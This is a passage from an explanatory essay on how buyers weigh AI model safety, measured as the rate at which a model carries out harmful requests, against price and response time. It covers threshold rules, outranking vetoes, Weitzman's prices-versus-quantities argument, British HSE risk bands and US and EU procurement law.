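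Smith then shows that the limit fails when outcomes are divided finely enough. In Smith's example, a pile of 10 million pills contains ten poisoned pills, and the rest are painkillers. A pill taken at random has a 1 in a million chance of being deadly, which is too high to ignore. But if each poisoned pill counts as a separate outcome, each has a chance of 1 in 10 million, which is below the limit, so all ten are left out of the calculation. A buyer could likewise leave out a 1% chance of a serious incident by dividing it into enough kinds of incident.

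Smith's solution is to ignore outcomes that would be abnormal, rather than those that are merely improbable. If a sober driver in a sound car had a fatal crash on a short trip, the crash would need a special explanation, such as tampered brakes. Drawing a poisoned pill from a pile that contains poisoned ones needs no such explanation, however finely we divide the possibilities. Smith tries to answer further objections to the proposal in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*.

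This may permit the trip to the pharmacy, but it does little to help someone choosing between A and B. Both models are known to carry out some harmful requests, so it would need no special explanation if either did so again. If those failures count as grave harms, the buyer can't ignore them and has to choose A at any price.

**One option is to cap how much a lower price can count.** The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how a cap can create an absolute priority using finite numbers. Suppose that saving lives can be worth at most 100 in total, however many are saved, and that killing an innocent person counts as −1,000. Killing someone for certain is then never justified, but taking up to a 10% risk of killing them can be.

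A buyer could add one percentage point to a model's attack success rate for each dollar it costs per million tokens, up to a maximum of ten points. Lower totals are better, so B comes first with 6 + 4 = 10, followed by A with 2 + 10 = 12 and C with 30 + 1 = 31. A would beat C even at $1,000, because its total can't rise above 12. The ranking can't form a cycle, because each model has a single total. But price stops counting above $10, so this buyer would pay $1,000 instead of $11 for the slightest gain in safety. Making the price penalty level off gradually would reduce this problem but not remove it.

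Huemer himself drops absolute priority and gives grave harms a very large but finite weight. If a harm that is sure to happen has weight W, a chance p of it has weight p × W. A company that would spend $100 million to prevent a death would then pay up to $100,000 to lower the chance of a death by one in a thousand, but only up to $100 to lower it by one in a million. Price would therefore hardly matter when a model offers the larger reduction in risk, but would usually decide the choice when it offers only the smaller one.

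That seems the better rule for most purchases. It requires someone to choose W, which many people who favour absolute priorities object to, and it allows a big enough saving to justify any risk. But a buyer who refuses to choose W still has to decide which small risks to accept.

### Purchases where the rule works

The objections matter much less when the options are equally safe. If two cloud providers offer the same open-weight model with the same filters, for example, the choice of provider doesn't affect the model's safety, so it makes sense for the buyer to follow the lexicographic rule and compare prices. Identical test scores for two different models are weaker evidence of equal safety, because the test may have been too easy or too short to reveal a difference.

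The rule also works better with a few broad safety grades than with percentages, because most differences due to luck fall within a grade. If the grades have fixed boundaries and every grade ranks above the next, no cycle can occur. But the ranking has to include neighbouring grades. Manzini and Mariotti consider people who can only class things as good, neutral or bad, and who rank only good against bad. If A is good, B neutral and E bad, the cycle returns.

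The result can also depend on where the grade boundaries lie. With a boundary at 5%, A gets a better grade than B and wins at any price. If the top grade extends to 8%, they tie and B wins because it is cheaper. The buyer should therefore set the boundaries before seeing the candidates, and retest any model that scores close to one.

A shortlist limits how much a buyer can give up by putting safety first. Suppose the only finalists are B and an equally fast model that carries out 2% of harmful requests and costs $4.50 per million tokens. A buyer who puts safety first would choose the second model, paying $0.50 more per million tokens to lower the rate of harmful requests carried out by 4 percentage points, or about $0.13 per point. Even the equal-weights buyer, who valued a point at $0.32, would make the same choice.

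## Minimum thresholds and the price hidden in them

A buyer who always puts safety first may have to pay any price for a tiny improvement. A minimum safety threshold avoids this by letting the buyer discard every model that falls below it, then choose among the rest on other grounds, often price. The Department for Communities and Local Government calls this a conjunctive rule, because an option has to meet every minimum, just as an applicant might need both a degree and a driving licence to get an interview.

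In the weighted-sum example, model A carries out 2% of harmful requests, B 6% and C 30%. To apply the rule, the buyer sets a maximum attack success rate and chooses the cheapest model within it.

| Maximum attack success rate | Models left | Choice | Price per million tokens | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% or more | A, B, C | C | $1 | 1 s |
| 6% to just under 30% | A, B | B | $4 | 2 s |
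| 2% to just under 6% | A | A | $10 | 4 s |
| Under 2% | none | – | – | – |

A 10% limit therefore selects B, and a 5% limit selects A.

Test results vary by chance, so a model can wrongly pass or fail. In a test of 100 requests that should be refused, a model that would carry out 6% of them in the long run has about a 44% chance of staying within a 5% limit. A cautious buyer can ask for evidence that the true rate is below the limit. Showing this with 95% confidence for a 5% limit takes at least 59 requests with no failures.

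### Vetoes in outranking methods

A veto also stops other merits from making up for a very bad score, but it works by comparing models in pairs. It belongs to a family of techniques called outranking methods, which Bernard Roy and colleagues began developing in France in the mid-1960s. In the best-known early version, ELECTRE I, model X outranks model Y if it passes two tests:

- **Concordance:** The buyer adds up the weights of the attributes on which X does at least as well as Y. The total must reach a chosen level.
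- **Discordance:** For each attribute on which X is worse than Y, the buyer divides the gap by the largest gap between any two models on the list. The biggest of these ratios must stay below a chosen level.

The discordance test is the veto. Suppose the three attributes have equal weights, the concordance total must reach 0.6, and the discordance ratio must stay below 0.5. C is cheaper and faster than B, so its concordance of 0.67 is high enough. But C's attack success rate is 24 points higher than B's, and the largest gap on the list is 28 points, so the discordance ratio is 0.86 and C does not outrank B. B outranks A, with a concordance of 0.67 and a discordance ratio of 0.14. B is then the only model that outranks another and is not outranked itself. Without the veto, C would outrank both A and B.

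This veto has the same weakness as rescaled weighted sums. If D joins the list with an attack success rate of 86%, the largest gap grows to 84 points. C's ratio against B falls to 0.29, the veto no longer applies, and C outranks every other model. The buyer can prevent this by stating the veto in percentage points, for example by never letting a model outrank one that is at least 15 points safer.

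Even then, the veto blocks a model only if a much safer one is available. If the developers of A and B withdraw them, C outranks D and the buyer gets C, which carries out 30% of harmful requests. A 10% limit would leave the buyer with no model, which may be the right outcome.

The Department for Communities and Local Government says outranking methods reflect political reality, since people who would suffer from an option's very poor result on one criterion will lobby against it. It still prefers weighted sums for most public decisions because they are easier to follow and audit.

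### What a tighter limit costs

Tightening the limit from 10% to 5% moves the buyer from B to A, which costs $6 more per million tokens and takes two seconds longer to respond. A company that uses a billion tokens a month would pay an extra $6,000 a month.

The shadow price of a limit is the extra money and time that tightening it by one unit adds. It isn't listed on any invoice, and a buyer can find it only by working out which model a slightly different limit would have selected. Between 10% and 5%, it averages $1.20 and 0.4 seconds per percentage point, but the whole increase comes just below 6%. Tightening the limit from 10% to 6% adds nothing, because B already meets the tighter limit, so the step from 6% to 5.9% adds the full $6 and two seconds.

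With more models to choose from, the cost would rise more smoothly. Suppose developers sold a model at every level of safety, and each model's price in dollars was 20 divided by its attack success rate in per cent. Tightening the limit from 10% to 9% would then add $0.22 to the price, tightening it from 5% to 4% would add $1, and tightening it from 2% to 1% would add $10.

Because of these costs, people often object that each threshold is a hidden trade-off that somebody made once. A security team that writes "at most 5%" into its policy has in effect decided that moving from B to A is worth $6 and two seconds, but the policy doesn't include either figure. If a second is worth $3, as before, the 10% limit leads to the same choice as any trade-off rate between $0.25 and $3 per point, and the 5% limit to the same choice as any rate above $3.

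If A's developer raises its price, the rate implied by the 5% limit rises too, without anyone reviewing the policy. The company's staff may never notice, because the policy ruled out B before anyone compared prices.

Setting the limit after seeing the scores makes this worse. A committee that already prefers A can propose 5%, while one that prefers B can propose 10%, and both numbers look like neutral safety standards. The Department for Communities and Local Government allows thresholds that are set independently and for accepted reasons, such as a safety threshold. It warns that choosing thresholds based on the options' scores can introduce bias, because the choice contains an unexamined judgement about which criteria matter most. It recommends thresholds mainly for shortening a long list of options.

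A buyer can answer part of the objection by publishing which model they would have chosen under slightly higher or lower limits, as in the table above. This makes the trade-off visible but does not remove it. Anyone who defends the limit still has to explain why a fixed number is better than a fixed trade-off rate.

### Why a fixed limit can beat a fixed rate

The best explanation comes from economics. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Weitzman asked whether an authority should control an activity by setting a price or a quantity, as when a government chooses between a pollution tax and an emission standard. A company's security team faces a similar choice if other teams pick the models. It can set a maximum attack success rate, or it can add an internal charge to each model's price for every percentage point of that rate.

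In Weitzman's model, producing an amount q of a good, such as clean air or, in this case, safety, costs C(q) and brings a benefit B(q). Each extra unit costs more than the last and brings less benefit. The authority wants the q that maximizes B(q) − C(q), which is where one more unit would cost exactly as much as it is worth.

An authority that knows both curves can reach this point with either a charge or a limit. At the smooth prices above, a team facing a charge of $0.80 per point would choose a model with a 5% attack success rate, because any other model would cost more in price and charge combined. Under a 5% limit, the team would choose the same model.

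The two instruments give different results when the authority has misjudged costs, for example if safety turns out to be half or twice as expensive as the security team expected.

| Actual price of models | With a 5% limit | With a charge of $0.80 per point |
|---|---|---|
| Half the expected price | 5%, for $2.00 | 3.5%, for $2.83 |
| As expected | 5%, for $4.00 | 5%, for $4.00 |
| Twice the expected price | 5%, for $8.00 | 7.1%, for $5.66 |

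The limit holds safety steady and lets the cost vary. The charge leads teams to buy more safety when it is cheap and less when it is expensive. (The prices leave out the charge itself, which stays inside the company.)

Whether the charge or the limit is better depends on how harm grows. If each percentage point of harmful answers does $0.80 of harm per million tokens, the charge is better. Price and harm together average $8.49 with the charge and $9.00 with the limit across the cases where safety is cheap and where it is expensive. But suppose human reviewers can deal with the harmful answers from a model at 5%, while any more reach the public, so that each point above 5% does $10 of harm instead of $0.80. The average with the limit is still $9.00, but the average with the charge rises to about $18 because teams choose the 7.1% model when safety is expensive.

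Weitzman derived a general formula for the advantage of a price over a fixed quantity:

Δ ≈ σ²B″ / (2C″²) + σ² / (2C″)

- σ² measures how uncertain the authority is about the cost of one more unit (it is the variance of that cost).
- C″ is how quickly the cost of each further unit rises.
- B″ is how quickly the benefit of each further unit changes. It is negative, because further units bring less benefit.

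The first term is negative and is the loss from letting the quantity vary. The second is the gain from using a price, which lets people buy more when costs are low. If σ² is 1 and C″ is 0.5, the gain is 1. With a nearly straight benefit curve (B″ = −0.1), the loss is 0.2, so the price is better by 0.8. With a sharply bent one (B″ = −2), the loss is 4, so the fixed quantity is better by 3. In general, the fixed quantity is better when the benefit curve bends more sharply than the cost curve. Greater uncertainty about costs doesn't change which one is better, but it increases the loss from choosing the wrong one.

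Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering each airline to supply some of the planes is inefficient, because some airlines could do it more cheaply than others. Offering a price per flight would fix that, but the number of flights would be uncertain, and too few would be disastrous. He also points out that a price can do very badly in more situations than a fixed quantity can, so planners who are unsure about the cost and benefit curves have a reason to prefer the quantity.

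Two of his other observations favour limits on AI models over charges. Fixed quantities work better when a good is most expensive just when it is most valuable, which may be true of safety if capable models are both more dangerous and harder to make safe. They also work better when a pass-or-fail test is much cheaper than exact measurement. Checking whether a model's rate stays under 5% usually takes far fewer requests than estimating that rate to a tenth of a point, as an accurate charge per point would require.

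A price works better when many independent producers contribute to the same result, because those who can improve cheaply will make most of the improvements. A company with fifty chatbots could use a price this way if only the total number of harmful answers mattered. It could also set one overall limit and let teams trade their shares of it. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, which extends Weitzman's analysis, finds that fixed separate limits can be more efficient than tradable ones when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes. If the benefits are independent of one another, tradable limits are never the best option. Extra caution in a recipe chatbot doesn't make up for dangerous advice from a medical chatbot, so the two should have separate limits.

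Weitzman's argument works only if harm grows faster as safety gets worse, but harm from deliberate misuse can grow more slowly as safety gets worse. Suppose an attacker makes 50 attempts, each with an independent chance of success.

| Attack success rate | Chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds |
|---|---|
| 30% | nearly 100% |
| 6% | 95% |
| 2% | 64% |
| 0.1% | 5% |

Most of the benefit comes from the last two percentage points, so neither a 10% nor a 5% limit does much to stop this attacker. Weitzman's formula doesn't apply here because it assumes that each further unit of safety is worth less than the one before. A limit of 0.1% could help, but showing that a model met it would take thousands of test requests, and there may be no model that does. Whether limits work is therefore a separate question from which safety properties should have one.

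### Floors that come too late

Recent tools combine limits with weighted scores, and the order of the two can change the result. With *MERCI Cards*, published in October 2026, a team selects a model in one step, normally by its weighted sum, and releases the finished system in a later one. A team that treats cost or response time as non-negotiable can instead set hard budgets and choose the model with the best weighted quality within them.

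Quality has no such limits during selection. At release, the system has to reach an overall threshold and a separate minimum on every quality dimension. The framework adds the separate minimums because a system could fail on one dimension and still pass on its average.

Suppose a team treats safety as its only quality dimension and requires an attack success rate of at most 10% at release. It weights safety at 0.2, and price and response time at 0.4 each. The selection score is the weighted safety score minus the weighted values of price and response time, which are rescaled first.

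| Model | Selection score | Attack success rate | Passes the release floor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.60 | 2% | Yes |
| B | −0.10 | 6% | Yes |
| C | 0.00 | 30% | No |

The team selects C, builds its system, and then finds that it can't release the system, although B was on the list and would have passed. Under the framework, the team should then try again, perhaps with a better prompt or a higher weight on safety. But if the team raises the weight from 0.2 to 0.25, it selects C again, because B wins only when the weight is above 0.28. Every round requires another evaluation, which is expensive if it involves human experts.

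Hard budgets can cause the same problem. With a maximum price of $3, only C is left, and the team fails at release. Raising the maximum to $4 would let in B, which would give the team a system it can release.

One good reason to wait until release is that teams may compare models without the reference material and instructions that the final system will include, and these could lower a model's failure rate. To allow for this, a team could apply a looser limit during selection, such as 20%, and the strict one at release. The looser limit would remove C at the start, and would also remove a model like D before its score could stretch the scale.

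### Blocks on an overall score

*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) combines a compensatory score with a limit in a different way. Its ProofAgent Index, published in July 2026, rates an AI agent's readiness for release. The index covers the agent's behaviour in tests, the quality of the instructions and information it works with, evidence that it complies with the rules, and the organisation's ability to monitor and control it. Each part gets a score from 0 to 100, and a weighted geometric mean combines the scores.

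As in Credo AI's overall score, good results on some measures can partly make up for a weak result on another. Bousetouane calls this "limited compensation" and does not rely on it to stop dangerous agents.

Certain findings trigger a hard block, which caps the final score just below the level an agent needs for release. They include a prohibited use, a critical safety failure, a breach of the rules on using tools, and missing evidence that a mandatory control is in place. If the required level is 70 and the cap is 69, an agent with a critical safety failure gets no more than 69, even if it scores 95 on everything else.

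Here, an agent without enough evidence in one of the four areas can't get a positive verdict until somebody supplies that evidence. Credo AI's revised tool does the reverse and fills gaps with estimates from similar models. Requiring the evidence protects the buyer from untested agents, but it also means the buyer has to pay for more tests or give up an agent that may be safe.

Bousetouane is affiliated with ProofAgent.ai, so he has an interest in persuading companies that they need such an index. In his tests in healthcare and finance, the index separated higher-risk set-ups from lower-risk ones. But the design doesn't depend on that result, and a buyer could add the same kind of block to any weighted score.

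### Trading inside a guarantee

A minimum threshold protects safety only if it applies to safety. *Chance-Constrained Personalized LLM Routing with Online Preference Learning* (Anjarlekar, Etesami and Srikant, 2026) describes a router that keeps costs low while guaranteeing a minimum share of satisfactory answers. In one test, the router had to have at least a 95% chance of satisfying the user with at least 80% of its answers.

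The router works by adjusting a number, λ, that acts as a moving shadow price. For each request, it chooses the model with the lowest value of

cost − λ × estimated chance of satisfying the user

λ goes up after an unsatisfactory answer and down after a satisfactory one. Suppose a cheap model costs 0.1 and satisfies users 70% of the time, while an expensive one costs 0.5 and satisfies them 95%. The router uses the cheap model until λ passes 1.6, then switches to the expensive one until enough good answers bring λ back down. It also aims slightly above the target to allow for bad luck. When Anjarlekar and colleagues removed either the adjustments to λ or this margin, costs fell but the router almost never met its guarantee.

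They then tried the router with five real models and 100 requests. A language model rated each answer for correctness, relevance, completeness, clarity, conciseness and safety, and a formula turned the six ratings into a simulated chance that the user would be satisfied. As the researchers relaxed the target, the router used the cheapest model, Qwen3.8-27B, more.

The formula starts by adding up the weighted ratings, so it is compensatory, meaning that higher ratings elsewhere can offset a lower safety rating. If all six ratings have equal positive weights, lowering an answer's safety rating by 0.3 and raising each of the other five by 0.06 doesn't change its chance of counting as satisfactory. The guarantee limits how many answers can be unsatisfactory overall, but not how many can be unsafe. Even if satisfaction depended only on safety, an 80% target would allow one answer in five to be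 unsafe.

In live use, users would report whether an answer satisfied them, which could be worse because someone who asks for help with fraud is satisfied when the model provides it. The router would then count the harmful answer as a success and lower λ.

Anjarlekar and colleagues compare their router with others in a table with a column headed "Safety", where a tick means that the router offers a satisfaction or safety guarantee. A buyer who read only that heading could easily misunderstand what the router guarantees. A separate limit on harmful answers, with its own λ, would prevent conciseness from making up for harm. The limit would still be a share of all answers, so the buyer would have to decide how many harmful ones to allow.

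### The British three-band approach

British safety regulators have combined limits and trade-offs for decades. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sets out the approach of the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety. It divides risks into three bands:

- **Unacceptable:** The regulator rules out the activity whatever its benefits, unless somebody can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to allow it.
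- **Tolerable:** People may accept the risk for the sake of the benefits, provided that those responsible keep it as low as reasonably practicable.
- **Broadly acceptable:** The risk is so small that the regulator doesn't usually ask for more, although any reasonably practicable precautions are still required by law.

HSE puts the upper boundary for the risk of death at about 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. The lower boundary is 1 in a million a year for both groups. HSE describes these figures as guidelines. For disasters, its limit is a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more people.

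In the middle band, employers have to weigh each precaution against its cost, but the law favours safety. Under the usual test, an employer may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) includes time and trouble as well as money in the cost, following a 1949 court case. It does not consider whether a company can afford the precaution, so small and large companies have to meet the same standard.

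Suppose a precaution would cut the annual risk of death for 1,000 workers from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 10,000. It would prevent 0.4 deaths a year on average. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the benefit is £800,000 a year, and an ordinary cost-benefit test would require the employer to spend up to that amount. If "grossly" means three times as much, the employer has to spend up to £2.4 million. (The £2 million and the multiplier are invented for the example.)

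A buyer of AI models could use the same structure by treating an attack success rate above 10% as unacceptable and one below 1% as broadly acceptable. This rules out C. A and B both fall in the middle band, where the buyer has to choose A, the safer model, unless its extra cost is grossly disproportionate. With equal weights, the buyer valued a percentage point at $0.32, so if "grossly disproportionate" means more than three times that value, the limit is $0.96 per point. A costs $3 more per point than B, counting price and waiting time, so the buyer may choose B. But if A cost $6 and were as fast as B, it would cost only $0.50 more per point, and the buyer would have to choose it. A 10% limit alone would still select B, because safety beyond the minimum wouldn't count.

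In Britain, the trade-off in the middle band governs most workplace safety decisions. HSE says that its upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, the annual death rate was 1 in 12,984 in farming, forestry and related work and 1 in 21,438 in construction, both far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. When nobody is close to breaching a limit, its shadow price is zero. The limit may still be useful as a backstop, but it doesn't make ordinary workplaces safer.

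The limits also reflect costs. HSE advises against most new housing near chemical plants if residents would face an annual risk of death above 10 in a million, which is ten times stricter than its general limit for the public. One reason it gives is that refusing permission for new houses is cheaper than making an existing development safer. This supports the objection that a threshold contains a trade-off, but here the regulator has explained the trade-off publicly.

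How far the law should favour safety over cost is now in dispute. *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025) reports that a 2011 judgment in the UK's highest court called the gross disproportion test an "unjustified gloss" on the law. In November 2025 a government-commissioned taskforce on nuclear regulation recommended replacing it with a test of what is proportionate to the risk. Nail's law firm had argued for essentially the same change. *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* (39 Essex Chambers, 2026) reports that the government supported all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations in March 2026. A statement published by the UK Parliament promised an independent panel to review how regulators and the nuclear industry interpret the three bands.

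The proposed test would keep the bands but could weaken the preference for safety in the middle band. If the buyer in the example valued a point at $0.32 and did not triple that value, even the cheaper, faster version of A would cost too much at $0.50 per point, and the buyer could stay with B.

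## How public procurement separates requirements from points

Governments also combine limits with trade-offs when they buy things, and procurement law usually makes them announce both before anyone bids. In a public tender, the buyer first rejects any bid that fails a requirement, then compares the rest on award criteria, which are attributes that earn points, such as price or delivery time. A council buying school buses might require seat belts and give points for fuel economy, so a bus without belts would be rejected however little fuel it used.

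The same property can be both required and scored. The council could require a braking distance of at most 40 metres and give points for anything shorter. A buyer of an AI model could likewise set a maximum attack success rate and give points for a lower one.

American federal agencies have a lot of freedom in how they do this. Under the FAR Council's *Part 15* (2026), the section of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) on negotiated purchases, an agency must consider quality in every competition and price in nearly every one, but safety is not a compulsory factor. The agency must publish every factor that will affect the award and each factor's relative importance, though it doesn't have to give numerical weights. It must also state whether the non-price factors together matter significantly more than price, about as much, or significantly less.

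### Two American methods on three bids

Suppose three suppliers offer an agency models A, B and C from the earlier examples. The agency expects to use a billion tokens a month and doesn't mind the differences in response time.

| Bid | Attack success rate | Price per month |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | $10,000 |
| B | 6% | $4,000 |
| C | 30% | $1,000 |

The simpler method is called "lowest price technically acceptable":

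1. The agency publishes its minimum requirements, here an attack success rate of at most 10%, and announces that the cheapest acceptable bid will win.
2. It checks each bid against the requirement. A and B pass, and C fails.
3. It compares the prices of A and B, and buys B.

The FAR text says that this approach "does not permit tradeoffs". That is true once the agency has set the limit, but choosing a limit of 10% rather than 5% was itself a trade-off between safety and price. With the limit at 10%, A's rate of 2% gives it no advantage over B's 6%, and B would still have won with 9.9%.

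The other main method is the best-value trade-off:

1. The agency publishes its factors and their importance. It might say that safety matters significantly more than price.
2. It rates each bid on safety, often in words such as "good" or "outstanding".
3. It asks whether the advantages of a more expensive bid "merit the additional cost". A costs $6,000 a month more than B and carries out four percentage points fewer harmful requests, so the agency has to decide whether a point is worth $1,500 a month.
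4. It chooses a bid and records its reasons.

Either A or B could win. C could also have won if the agency had set no safety limit and treated safety only as a factor. B costs $3,000 a month more than C and is 24 points safer, so an agency that valued a point at less than $125 a month would buy C. The trade-off method gives credit for extra safety, but without a requirement it also allows a low price to make up for very poor safety.

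The 2026 text describes a third method, "highest technically rated with a fair and reasonable price". The agency ranks the bids on everything except price and takes the highest-ranked one whose price is reasonable. If safety were the only technical factor, this would be a lexicographic rule with a ceiling on price. The agency would buy A as long as $10,000 was a fair price for A, even if it didn't think the improvement over B was worth $6,000.

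Some people favour choosing the lowest-priced acceptable bid because it is quick and leaves little room for favouritism or dispute. When the government restricted this method for civilian agencies, one commenter predicted slower purchases and higher prices without better service. In the final rule, published in *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2021), DoD, GSA, and NASA replied that the method was still appropriate for many purchases. But a civilian agency may use it only if, among other conditions, the agency would gain "no, or minimal, value" from a bid that exceeded the minimum requirements. Agencies must also avoid the method as far as practicable for purchases that are mainly of information technology services, cybersecurity services or protective equipment.

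An agency that would pay substantially more for A's lower rate therefore shouldn't choose by lowest price. The rule is looser for goods and doesn't stop agencies from buying most computer equipment this way. A model that the supplier runs and the agency uses over the internet is probably a service, but a copy that the agency installs on its own servers is harder to classify.

### The defence ban

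Congress banned the lowest-price method for some military equipment in 2016 and amended the ban in 2017. The ban covers personal protective equipment, such as helmets and body armour, and aviation critical safety items, such as engine parts whose failure could bring down an aircraft. It applies when poor quality or failure could cause combat casualties.

Suppose an army requires helmets that stop a fragment travelling at 650 metres per second. One supplier offers a helmet that just meets the requirement for $300, and another offers one that stops fragments at 800 metres per second for $330. If the contract must go to the cheapest helmet that meets the requirement, the army has to buy the first one. This rule gives no credit for safety above the requirement, so bidders who know the rule have little reason to offer more than the army requires.

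The ban ensures that officers can weigh extra safety for soldiers against price. DoD's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2019), the rule that put the ban into effect, describes the law as favouring the trade-off method when the military buys certain safety items. An officer who compares the two helmets may still decide that the better one isn't worth another $30. The army still rejects any helmet that fails the minimum requirement.

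One commenter asked the Department of Defense (DoD) to allow selection by lowest price only where the risk of unsuccessful performance was minimal. DoD refused because Congress had not included that condition. But the defence rules, like the civilian ones, allow the method only when exceeding the minimum requirements would bring little or no value, and DoD explained that "value" covers non-monetary benefits such as "lower performance risk". A military buyer who would pay more for a lower risk of failure therefore can't select by lowest price, even for equipment that the ban doesn't name.

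### What the 2025–2026 rewrite changed

In April 2025 the president ordered the government to remove everything from the FAR that was neither required by statute nor essential to sound procurement. Agencies have since adopted new text through class deviations, which replace the printed regulation until formal rulemaking is complete.

For civilian agencies, the rewrite moved the limits on lowest-price selection without changing their substance. Jones's *Class Deviation No. 2026-15 from the Federal Acquisition Regulation*, which adopts the text for the Department of Transportation, lists the trade-off and lowest-price methods as relocated. It lists as additions the highest-rated method and phased purchasing, in which an agency makes separate awards at different stages.

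The defence ban also moved, and its wording changed slightly. In May 2026 the printed defence regulation, DFARS's *Source Selection Processes and Techniques* (2026), still had the old version at section 215.101-2-70. That version applied when the unit that needed the equipment advised the contracting officer that failure could result in combat casualties. Since 16 March, however, officers have had to use the version at section 215.103-270 of DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 15* (2026), which drops the step about advice and covers designated items whose quality or failure could result in combat casualties.

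The new wording may make it harder to escape the ban on the grounds that nobody sent the advice. The difference is probably small in practice, since the unit still has to designate protective equipment as such. DoD couldn't have removed the ban without Congress.

None of this text is final. The government proposed a permanent version of FAR Part 15 on 18 September 2026 and took comments until 19 October, with no date for a final rule, according to *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations* (2026) describes the same order for the defence regulation, with deviations first and formal rulemaking afterwards. The deviations apply until the rules are final.

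### When a losing bid changes the winner

American officials usually make the trade-off by written judgement. European buyers more often use a formula, partly because the EU's 2014 procurement directive generally makes them publish the weight of each criterion. A common formula scores each price relative to the cheapest bid:

price points = maximum points × (lowest price / bid's price)

Suppose a buyer awards up to 40 points for price by this formula and up to 60 for safety on a fixed scale. A model loses three safety points for each percentage point of its attack success rate, so it gets none at 20% or above. The buyer sets no minimum requirement.

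| Bid | Safety points | Price points without C | Total without C | Price points with C | Total with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 54 | 16 | 70 | 4 | 58 |
| B | 42 | 40 | 82 | 10 | 52 |
| C | 0 | – | – | 40 | 40 |

B wins if only A and B bid. If C also bids, C comes last but A beats B, so the buyer pays A's $10,000 a month instead of B's $4,000 because of a bid it would never have accepted.

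This is a form of the rank reversal that affects weighted sums, but here the extra bid helps the safest and most expensive model. Without C, B's $6,000 price advantage over A is worth 24 points. C's very low price reduces that advantage to 6 points, while A keeps its 12-point lead on safety. A's supplier could exploit this by persuading a friendly company to submit a cheap bid that was bound to lose.

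A safety requirement would help here if the buyer excluded C before working out the lowest price. It wouldn't help against a very cheap bid that met the requirement. A more reliable solution is to fix the price scale in advance, for example at four points for every $1,000 below $10,000. A then gets 54 in total, B gets 66 and C gets 36, so B wins whether or not C bids. Fixed scales also let suppliers calculate their own scores before bidding. Portugal's 2008 public contracts code banned formulas in which a bid's score depends on other bids.

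### Why a buyer may understate the value of quality

Even with fixed scales, the published weights may not be the buyer's real ones. *Design Competition through Multidimensional Auctions* (Yeon-Koo Che, 1993) shows that a buyer can gain by announcing a lower weight on quality than its real one, because suppliers know their own costs and the buyer doesn't.

Suppose a basic model carries out 15% of harmful requests, and two suppliers can make it safer. Removing n percentage points costs Supplier S $500 × n² a year and Supplier T $1,000 × n². The buyer values each point at $12,000 a year and scores bids as follows:

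score = announced value per point × points removed − price

If the buyer announces its true value of $12,000, the competition goes like this:

1. T's best offer is to remove 6 points at its cost of $36,000. This scores 72,000 − 36,000, or 36,000, and T can't beat that without losing money.
2. S needs to score only slightly more than T. Its most profitable offer is to remove 12 points, because a thirteenth would cost $12,500 and add only $12,000 to the price it could charge.
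3. S wins with a price of about $108,000. The work costs S $72,000, so it makes a profit of $36,000.

If the buyer announces $8,000 instead, T's best offer removes 4 points and scores 16,000. S removes 8 points and charges about $48,000, of which $16,000 is profit. The model is less safe because S removes 4 fewer points, which the buyer values at $48,000, but the buyer saves $60,000.

The lower weight benefits the buyer because S is better at improving safety than T is. The more the buyer rewards safety, the further S pulls ahead of T, and the more S can charge and still beat T. Reducing the weight forgoes some improvements that were worth their cost, but it cuts S's profit by more than the value lost.

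If the buyer instead set a pass mark for safety and took the lowest price, both suppliers would have to reach that mark, and S would charge slightly less than it would cost T to do so.

| Buyer's rule | Attack success rate | Price | Value of the improvement minus price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announce $12,000 per point | 3% | $108,000 | $36,000 |
| Announce $8,000 per point | 7% | $48,000 | $48,000 |
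| Require 3%, take the lowest price | 3% | $144,000 | $0 |
| Require 7%, take the lowest price | 7% | $64,000 | $32,000 |

At each level of safety, the buyer pays more with the pass mark than with the formula. T is bad at reaching 3%, so requiring it removes most of the competition. Under the formula, T can put pressure on S by offering a less safe but much cheaper model. A buyer should expect strict requirements to raise the price wherever few suppliers can meet them.

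Che's result depends on the buyer keeping to the announced rule. Once the bids are in, a buyer that really values a point at $12,000 may be tempted to pick a safer bid that scored lower. Suppliers who expect this will ignore the published weights. Procurement law makes the announcement more believable, because a losing bidder can challenge an award that departs from the published criteria.

The result also assumes that the buyer's valuation includes everyone the model might harm. If a point is worth $12,000 to the agency but much more to the public, the agency saves money by announcing $8,000 while other people bear the additional harm. Outsiders also can't tell how much an agency values safety from the weight it publishes, because the best weight to publish can differ from the true one.

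### American rules for buying AI

The main new American rule is a contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for much of the federal government. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), told contracting officers to put the clause in every solicitation and contract for AI capabilities. After two rounds of public comment, GSA issued a revised version as a class deviation, effective on 19 October 2026. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, describes several conditions that bear on safety:

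- The government may run automated tests of a language model for safety, truthfulness, bias and other factors.
- It may suspend use of the model at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the supplier fixed the problem.
- The supplier must report within seven days any material change that weakens the model's safety guardrails or makes its answers less truthful.

Because these are conditions, a supplier can't make up for refusing them by offering a lower price. They earn no points, since every supplier accepts the same terms. But the reported conditions set no maximum attack success rate. C's supplier could accept all three and still deliver a model that carries out 30% of harmful requests. It wouldn't have to report this, because the duty to report covers changes for the worse, and C would have had that rate from the start. The agency would have to test C and decide for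 itself whether to suspend it.

Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that some people who commented on the drafts were relieved by the result but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

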